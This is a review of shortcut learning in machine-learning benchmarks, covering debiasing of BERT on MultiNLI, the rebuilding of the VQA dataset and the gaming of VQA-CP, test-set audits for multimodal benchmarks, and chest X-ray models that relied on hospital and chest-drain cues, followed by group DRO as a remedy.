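| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | −1.6 (one run) | 61.1 ± 1.1 to 69.2 ± 2.6 (+8.1) |
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.24 to 83.54 (−0.70) | 62.40 to 69.19 (+6.79) |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 ± 0.3 to 84.3 ± 0.1 (0.0) | 61.1 ± 1.1 to 69.1 ± 1.2 (+8.0) |

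The random seed affects scores far more on HANS than on MultiNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On the word-overlap pairs in HANS where the correct answer is "not entailment", they scored from 5% to 55%. These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point swing on them moves the overall HANS score by about 8 points, as much as the best repairs did.

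Those are the extremes of 100 runs. The five unrepaired runs by Utama and colleagues differed much less, so the 8-point gains they reported are probably real. The small difference Clark and colleagues found between reweighting and the product of experts could easily be chance. The 100 runs also show that two copies of BERT with the same MultiNLI score may handle word overlap very differently, so a developer can learn little about this from the standard test.

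Part of the gain from confidence regularisation was unrelated to the cue. When Utama and colleagues trained the second model on the teacher's unaltered probabilities, the HANS score still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. The full method raised accuracy on the plain word overlap examples only slightly, from 72.4% to 73.3%. Most of the improvement came from the other two groups of examples, and all the repaired models stayed below the crowd workers' 76%.

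### When a repair looks like progress

Whether the product of experts improved BERT depends on how much weight each test gets. If a share *w* of the examples that matter are like those in HANS and the rest are like those in MultiNLI, the repair breaks even when *w* × gain = (1 − *w*) × loss, or

*w* = loss / (loss + gain)

Using the figures from Clark and colleagues, the required weight on HANS is 1.27 / 6.79, or about 19%. For reweighting, it is about 9%. Confidence regularisation does not reduce accuracy on MultiNLI, so any weight on HANS is enough.

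The 261 examples that break the word-overlap rule are less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training data, and the test set comes from the same source. These harder cases therefore have almost no effect on a MultiNLI leaderboard score, and a developer who uses the product of experts will rank lower. Such cases make up half of HANS because its designers chose that proportion. Neither proportion is an estimate of how often users will give the model such sentences.

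The lost points could also have come from the shortcut, in which case the lower score is a more accurate measure of the model's ability. Utama and colleagues found some support for this. Most of the loss from the product of experts came on examples that the bias-only model could solve, and adding the bias-only model back after training restored both the old MultiNLI score and the old, poor HANS score. But they argued that a model that had really improved should still get the easy examples right. If it misjudges a true entailment because it has learned to discount overlapping words, the retraining has introduced a new kind of error.

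This happened when researchers trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions from Quora. Duplicates usually share many words, so the researchers used PAWS, which contains questions with scrambled word order, as the shifted test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Quora, duplicates | Quora, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
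| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

The product of experts fixed far more of the errors on non-duplicates, but it also made BERT miss many real duplicates. Confidence regularisation had a smaller effect on both, and this time it too lowered the standard score. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which they say had too few examples without the cue to learn from. The bias-only model was both right and very confident on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI.

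The effects were smaller when the cue was telltale words in the hypothesis. On the hard part of MultiNLI's matched section, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 76.8% to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on the development set by 0.8 points. Confidence regularisation caused no loss on the development set but again gained less, reaching 78.3% on the hard part. A developer who wants to remove the cue may therefore have to accept a lower standard score.

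### Should a model ignore these cues?

All of these repairs assume that the model is better off relying less on the cue. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strict view that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a test of language understanding. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically. A model that relies on the word alone has learned about reviewers' habits rather than how words combine to produce meaning. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one word. In SNLI, for example, each label would have a probability of one third whether or not the hypothesis contained "cat".

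Real datasets fail this condition because their writers have habits. In the paper's simplified model with two labels, a writer starts from balanced examples but, with probability *r*, rejects each one that pairs a certain word with one of the labels. The other label then accompanies 1 / (2 − *r*) of the word's appearances. If *r* is 0.5, this share is two thirds, and collecting more data the same way does not bring it back to a half.

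To find such words, they used a standard statistical test:

z = (observed share − expected share) / √[ expected share × (1 − expected share) / *n* ]

where *n* is the number of times the word appears. For the word "no" in Bowman's 2020 sample, with 88% of 461 appearances in contradictions against an expected 33%, z is about 25. After the correction that Gardner and colleagues made for testing 28,000 words, anything above about 5 counts as an artifact. A word with only 36% of its appearances under one label would also qualify if it appeared 50,000 times, since its z would be about 13. Pointwise mutual information, the measure in the 2018 work, would rank such a word low. The test turned up many more artifacts in SNLI than researchers had previously reported, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to".

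Some words that serve as shortcuts also affect the correct label because of what they mean. Joshi and colleagues call a feature necessary to the extent that removing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, and the same is true of word overlap between two sentences. A model has to use such features together with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from the internal state of the language model RoBERTa, accuracy fell sharply on pairs of sentences that shared many words but where the first did not imply the second. Erasing an artificial cue, two exclamation marks they had planted in the data, did little harm.

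This is strong evidence against making a model unable to detect the cue. Gardner and colleagues, however, were asking for balanced datasets, in which "not" can still change the meaning of a sentence but doesn't predict the label by itself. Retraining also does not seem to stop models from detecting the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the cue can be easier to extract from a model's internal state after retraining than before.

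Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubted that balancing could work. They imagined a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, yet a model can memorise the two-word phrases and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing the phrases as well would only move the problem to longer ones. If the developer balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the model would have nothing left to learn. They left open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

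They also thought complete balancing would be undesirable. When a text leaves something out, people rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model that had unlearned all of them would understand less.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue convincingly against perfect balance, but a developer rarely needs it. They accept that partial balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults. Their objection about lost knowledge applies to training data, so a maintainer can still balance a test set without taking any knowledge away from the models.

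Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asked which correlations are worth removing. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to break down among reviewers with other tastes. Conversely, adding "not" to a sentence reverses its sentiment, but the word predicts nothing by itself if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Word counts cannot distinguish these cases, so Eisenstein concluded that a developer needs knowledge of the task.

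This approach gives little help with the cues that started the debate. Negation affects whether one sentence contradicts another, so it is not an artifact to remove by Eisenstein's criterion, although models clearly relied on it too much. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither his criterion nor that of Gardner and colleagues can distinguish negation from other meaningful words. Joshi and colleagues argue that models need more examples of the unusual combinations, or greater capacity to learn from the few they have. For word overlap, that would mean more sentence pairs with matching words but different meanings, as in McCoy and colleagues' extra training data.

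### What has changed since BERT

BERT's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In a comparison by Joshi and colleagues, RoBERTa, a larger model from 2019, got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, compared with 12.9% for BERT. Developers can also use a modern language model without training it on a dataset like MultiNLI. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended this in 2022 because it gives the model less chance to learn the dataset's quirks, though they warned that the model may pick up others from its general training text.

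The old datasets have not changed, and smaller models trained on them still learn the old cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a model called ELECTRA-Small scored 61.6% on SNLI when given only the hypothesis and 89.4% when given both sentences. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that models detecting fake news and sarcasm in three languages used text length as a shortcut. Its recommendations include testing on a second dataset and checking accuracy with length held constant. These results don't show how often the largest text models of 2026 use such cues.

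More direct evidence comes from large models that handle both pictures and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on questions built around 124 misleading patterns in images, and even the best often followed the pattern. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts. Another possibility is that extra training on a narrow set of artificial examples damaged unrelated skills. If so, better-chosen training data might avoid some of the loss.

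## Visual question answering: a benchmark rebuilt so that guessing stopped working

A developer who retrains a model to ignore a cue usually loses points that rivals keep. In visual question answering, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test instead. They released a rebuilt version in 2017 and moved the field's annual contest to it, so all competitors had to start again at the same time. Guessing produced lower scores on the new version, though they were still substantial.

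### Answering without the picture

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Paid workers wrote three questions for each photograph, with instructions to stump a "smart robot" and to write only questions that needed the picture. Ten other people answered each question, and a model gets full credit if its answer matches the answer given by at least three of them.

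A model given only the question scored 50.39%, and the same kind of model given the picture as well scored 57.75%. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. People scored 40.81% without the picture and 83.30% with it. The question-only model probably outscored people without the picture because it had learned from the training set which answers were common. For questions beginning "How many", adding the picture lowered one model's accuracy from 43.78% to 40.33%.

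Some of these guesses rely on general knowledge, such as answering "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, and others on accidental patterns in the dataset. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. The workers could see the photograph as they wrote, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. They had followed the instruction to write questions that needed the picture, but the answers were still predictable across the dataset as a whole.

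### A second picture for every question

Goyal and colleagues, who included two of the first dataset's creators, tried to give every question a second picture with a different answer:

1. For each photograph, they used an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar photographs in the collection.
2. A worker saw the question, its old answer and the 24 photographs, and picked one where the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong.
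3. Ten more workers answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.
4. Both photographs went into the new dataset, VQA v2, with the same question.

Batra, Parikh and colleagues (2018), who ran the annual contest, illustrated this with the question "Who is wearing glasses?" The answer is "man" for one picture and "woman" for a similar one. A model that ignores the picture must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

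In the old data, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". A model could often guess correctly from the opening words alone. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have prevented this, because opposite biases can cancel out in the overall count.

The workers found a second picture for about 479,000 questions. Each of these pictures then needed ten answers, nearly 4.8 million in all. For 22% of the questions, the workers chose "not possible", for instance because none of the 24 photographs showed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of the second pictures, the most common answer was the same as for the original picture. The finished dataset had about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, almost twice as many as before.

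This was a large job, but it avoided the problem that had made the repairs to MultiNLI fail. Nobody had to write new text, so the workers' writing habits could not leave new clues. The two halves of each pair have exactly the same wording.

The table shows five methods' percentage scores before and after the change. For the third column of scores, the methods were trained on a balanced set about as large as the old training set, and for the last column, on the full new training set.

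| Method | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training (same size), new test | New training (full), new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Baseline with picture | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt (another 2016 model) | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| MCB (2016 contest winner) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

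Accuracy fell by six to seven points for the models that used the picture. MCB's largest drop was on yes/no questions, from 81.20% to 70.40%. Retraining recovered much of the loss, but MCB gained more from doubling the data (3.1 points) than from balancing it (1.9 points).

Guessing still worked to some extent, since the question-only model got 43.01% on the new test. But the picture now mattered more. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12.2 points to 16.1 after both trained on the full new data.

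The six-point fall is an imprecise measure of the inflation gap. Goyal and colleagues point out that the second pictures closely resemble the first, so even a model that relies on the picture may have trouble telling them apart.

### How the contest moved

The models in the table stayed in the same order, as they had on the hard part of SNLI. But Goyal and colleagues had rebuilt the test because they worried that guessing gave a false impression of progress and hid differences between models. In the 2016 contest, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions.

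The maintainers could also require people to use the new version, because they ran the contest. They released the new training data in March 2017 and opened the test server in April, with entries due by the end of June. On the VQA (2017) website, they told researchers using the new dataset to compare their results with the new leaderboard. Every team had to train and submit a model for that year's contest anyway, so switching did not put any entrant at a disadvantage to rivals with higher scores on the old version.

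The organisers retrained the best single model from 2016 on the new data as a fixed point for comparison, though they did not re-score the full old leaderboard. According to Batra and colleagues, the 2017 winner beat that model by 6.7 points, and the 2018 winner scored another 3.4 points higher. A team could therefore show progress within months of the reset. The contest was still using the same dataset in its fifth year, according to the VQA (2020) announcement.

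Goyal and colleagues later analysed the 2017 entries. The top four now differed by 3.47 points on yes/no questions, although their spread on questions with other kinds of answers had shrunk from 7.03 points to 0.75. All the entries still relied on common answers. Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points when the analysis excluded questions whose answer was the most common in the training set for that question type, and by 14 to 16 points when it excluded those with either of the two most common answers. Rare answers may also be harder to get right, so guessing may not explain the whole drop.

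### Gaming the reversed test

VQA v2 still had similar answer frequencies in its training and test sets. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redivided the existing questions to create VQA-CP ("changing priors"), where these frequencies differ between the two sets. They grouped the questions by their first few words and answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the…" questions with the answer "white" went into training, those with the answer "black" might go into the test set.

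The new split needed no new labels, and every model tested scored lower on it. On the version made from VQA v2, MCB scored 36.33%, compared with 59.71% on the ordinary split. A question-only model fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. Two other models swapped places in the ranking.

Researchers then designed many methods to raise scores on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that most of these methods exploited the way the test was made. Damien Teney had himself led the team that won the 2017 contest, with the model described in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017).

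Because each group went entirely to either the training set or the test set, an answer that was common in training for a given type of question was usually rare in the test. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that used only this fact, ignoring the picture and everything in the question after its opening words. It counted the training answers for each of 65 question openings, replaced each count with its reciprocal, and picked an answer at random with those reciprocals as weights. If 90 training questions with some opening had the answer "no" and 10 had "yes", the weights would be 1/90 and 1/10, and the program would answer "yes" 90% of the time.

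The program correctly answered 83.25% of yes/no questions and 49.30% of number questions. The best published results in the comparison were 72.78% and 31.12%, both from methods by Clark and colleagues, who had also tested the product of experts on MultiNLI.

They tried two other tricks on a standard model. The first was to block the model's top-ranked answer and use its next choice. The second, which resembles several published methods, was to train the model on extra copies of the questions with random pictures and penalise it for giving the right answer to those. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for 8,000 questions they held out from the training data, where the answer frequencies are not reversed.

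| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All reversed test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Random answers, reversed frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Top answer blocked | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| Random-picture training (strong) | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

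Random-picture training beat the best published overall score, 52.01%, but nearly all of its gain was on yes/no and number questions, where a model can score well by reversing the usual answer. It gained only 0.25 points on the other questions and lost more than 10 points on the held-out set. A weaker penalty gained about 2 points on the other questions, and Teney and colleagues thought this gain might be a real improvement.

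Two common habits had made such problems hard to notice. VQA-CP had no separate set for choosing a model's settings, so many researchers chose them by the test score, which could lead a developer to reverse the answers unintentionally. Most researchers also checked for damage by retraining the method on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are more evenly balanced and reversing them has less effect. For strong random-picture training, this check showed a loss of 2.7 points instead of 10.5.

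Teney and colleagues wanted to keep VQA-CP. They recommended testing the same trained model on both reversed and ordinary questions, and focusing on questions whose answers are not "yes", "no" or a number. They wanted future benchmarks to include several different shifts, because a method built around one known reversal would be less likely to pass them all.

VQA v2 is harder to game this way because a rule based only on a question's wording can't give two different answers to the same question.

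### Training on the test set as an audit

Newer benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text have the same weakness. Some maintainers remove questions that a language model can answer without the picture. MMStar removed such questions before choosing its final set by hand, and MMMU-Pro removed them from MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argued that this check misses patterns a model could learn later. They proposed that maintainers look for such patterns before release:

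1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any pictures.
3. Score it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
4. Compare the result with the same model's score before this training.

Each question also gets a score from a model that never trained on it, so the maintainer can see which questions are easiest to guess. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos. The table shows the results for the language model Qwen2-7B. The score is the average probability that the model gave to the right option for multiple-choice questions, and a measure of how close its answer was for numerical ones.

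| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, use questions generated from templates, and members of Brown's team had helped create both benchmarks. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench had the answer "2", the same default as in the first VQA dataset. Nearly all the dishwashers in its videos were about 90 cm in their longest dimension, so a model could give their size without the video.

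Even when the gain is small, models may be able to answer many of a benchmark's questions without the picture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions that way, apparently using knowledge from its training, so maintainers need both checks.

Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules for each type of question to remove 2,768 (54%) of VSI-Bench's questions. They tested the result on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. An automatic method, which removed the most guessable questions in batches and repeated the audit after each batch, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

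As a control, the researchers removed 100 of the 900 questions in MMMU. The difference between another model's scores with and without the picture rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range produced by removing questions at random. This fits the audit, which had found little in MMMU that a model could learn as a shortcut.

The pruned VSI-Bench also has problems. Pruning removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new score measures a different mix of skills. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns, but they did not repeat the audit on the finished set. They released the pruned set as a separate test instead of a replacement, so developers can still report the original score.

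## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital or the treatment

A chest X-ray contains signs of which hospital took it and how doctors were already treating the patient. Three studies between 2018 and 2021 found that models relied on these signs. Other researchers responded with new labels and new training methods, but none of the three studies reports a correction by a dataset's owner.

### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

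In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks, modelled on the earlier CheXNet, to detect pneumonia, and tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and from different ones.

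The table shows each network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
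| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, yet at each hospital it did about as well as a network trained only there. Its higher combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ranked images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861.

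Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's score for detecting pneumonia was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the score on new patients from the two hospitals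 to 0.899 but lowered it in Indiana to 0.641.

On the full data, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in Indiana, but its score of 0.815 there was still the highest of the three networks. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the ranking could be due to chance. A large drop at a new hospital shows only that the original score was inflated, and a network with a smaller drop may be no better.

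Zech and colleagues recommended testing models at a variety of hospitals before using them. They do not report any change to the NIH dataset, and it is hard to say what its owners should have changed. The shortcut appeared when researchers pooled data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, so neither hospital could have prevented it by correcting its own images.

### A treatment that gave away the diagnosis

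A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes that a public copy of CheXNet made on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset. Many of the pneumothoraces the model missed were in patients without a drain.

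The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain", and 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, and they least needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The drain may not explain the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the labels were also more accurate for patients with drains, and an untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) partly controls for size by including only small pneumothoraces. Before full retraining for the task, most of the models it tested did well on images with a drain, but all did no better than guessing on images without one.

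Drains can also cause performance gaps that seem unrelated to them. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that this difference was no longer statistically significant once the test data was balanced for drains, which suggests that much of it came from how often each sex had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention no response from the NIH or from CheXNet's developers. Outsiders added the drain labels that exist. In 2024, *Slicing Through Bias* still had none for the NIH images without a pneumothorax. For *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (2022), Saab, Hooper and colleagues labelled drains by hand in 1,951 X-rays from another public dataset, SIIM-ACR, and released the labels. Researchers also use SIIM-ACR to avoid the flaws in the NIH labels,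 because a radiologist has outlined each pneumothorax in it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, repeats its main experiment on SIIM-ACR for this reason.

These outlines also made it possible to reduce the model's reliance on tubes. A model trained only on yes/no labels can use anything in the picture, but one trained to mark the pneumothorax has to find it. Saab and colleagues measured robustness to tubes and got an AUC of 0.46 with yes/no labels, 0.72 with boxes drawn around the pneumothorax and 0.82 with exact outlines.

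Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, took a different approach at IBM Watson Health. Their software first finds the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, and detects tubes separately. They report similar performance with and without tubes, and a state-of-the-art score on a public benchmark. If these results hold, the repair did not lower the model's benchmark score, whereas most of the repairs to BERT did. But it required more elaborate software, and Saab's method required much more expensive labels.

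### COVID-19 detectors and their data sources

In early 2020, developers wanted to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays but had few images of infected patients. Many took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of model to see what it had learned.

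DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. In the second, both kinds came from the region of Valencia in Spain, though from different collections and periods. They reported that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when models trained on the first dataset were tested on the second, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the reverse case. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost about half of their apparent ability in the first case and about 60% in the second, so drawing both groups of patients from one region had not solved the problem.

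Performance also dropped for simpler models and for models tested only on positive cases where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second result means the drop was not just due to infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model was also using other features. Some of these were real signs of disease, since the image-generating networks the researchers trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. But the networks also changed the markers and the edges of the picture.

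Testing a model at a new hospital cannot catch every shortcut of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those that supplied the training data. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both sets of hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

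DeGrave and colleagues advised developers to collect images the way hospitals would when using the model. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds a more specific suggestion from DeGrave and Janizek that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. It also explains that they had to audit copies because developers had published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. The audit therefore did not produce a corrected score for any particular developer. DeGrave and colleagues do not report that anybody withdrew a model or dataset.

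At least one early public dataset, COVIDx, still contained shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) audited datasets by training networks to detect one kind of shortcut at a time. In COVIDx, which came from computer scientists, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals showed no such differences, though they could still have other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. It offers developers a free tool for checking their images before training.

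### Training for the worst group

A developer who has labels for the shortcut can train a model to do well even where the shortcut fails. The usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. For a pneumothorax model, the developer divides the training images into four groups, according to whether the patient has a pneumothorax and whether there is a drain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

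min over θ of [ max over *g* of E( ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) | *g* ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *g* for a group, and ℓ for the loss on an image *x* with the correct label *y*. E is the average over the images in that group. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so the model cannot make up for failures on a small group by doing slightly better on a large one. The method needs the group labels only for training, so a hospital can use the model without specifying which patients have drains.

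In a made-up test set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 show a pneumothorax. As in the NIH test set, 80% of those 200 patients have a drain.

| Group | X-rays | Right, ordinary training | Right, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 160 | 152 (95%) | 144 (90%) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 40 | 16 (40%) | 30 (75%) |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 780 | 741 (95%) | 702 (90%) |
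| All | 1,000 | 919 (91.9%) | 891 (89.1%) |

Average accuracy falls by 2.8 points, while worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst) rises from 40% to 75%. If we use error rates in place of the loss, the first model is better by the objective of ordinary training, with an average error of 8.1% instead of 10.9%, but the second is better by the objective of group DRO, with a highest group error of 25% instead of 60%.

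The second model detects 14 more untreated pneumothoraces than the first, but it misses 8 more treated ones and raises 83 false alarms instead of 49. An emergency department would probably accept that, because the untreated patients are the ones in danger.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found the same pattern on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is negation words. The table compares percentages for ordinary training and the group method.

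| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 96.6 | 60.0 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 93.5 | 41.1 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 81.4 | 65.7 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues got these gains only by stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Otherwise, a large network can learn its training examples so thoroughly that the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group for the method to improve. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1%.

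In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), the method also worked on medical images, improving accuracy on the groups where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. But a developer using the NIH data would first have to label the drains, including those in patients without a pneumothorax. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this need for expert labels as an obstacle in medicine. It also notes that many methods raise worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy.

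### When a clinical cue is legitimate

To use group DRO, someone must first decide which cues the model should not rely on. This is fairly easy for the chest drain if the model is meant to find new cases, because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis, so patients who still need one don't have it. But someone counting past pneumothoraces in a hospital archive could reasonably use drains as evidence.

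Portable scanners are a harder case because hospitals use them for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their use is a sign of serious illness. Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia model could learn this and give portable X-rays a higher probability of disease. Such a model might work well at new hospitals too, because they use portable scanners for the same reason. This could be useful in software that only sorts X-rays by urgency. But a doctor who has already seen how ill the patient is would count that information twice if they treated the score as evidence from the lungs.

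Even among portable X-rays, the scanner can give a model a clue about pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable image came from an inpatient ward, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, or from the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two used scanners from different manufacturers. Relying on the scanner is harder to defend than relying on portability, because the cue would change if the hospital bought new equipment.

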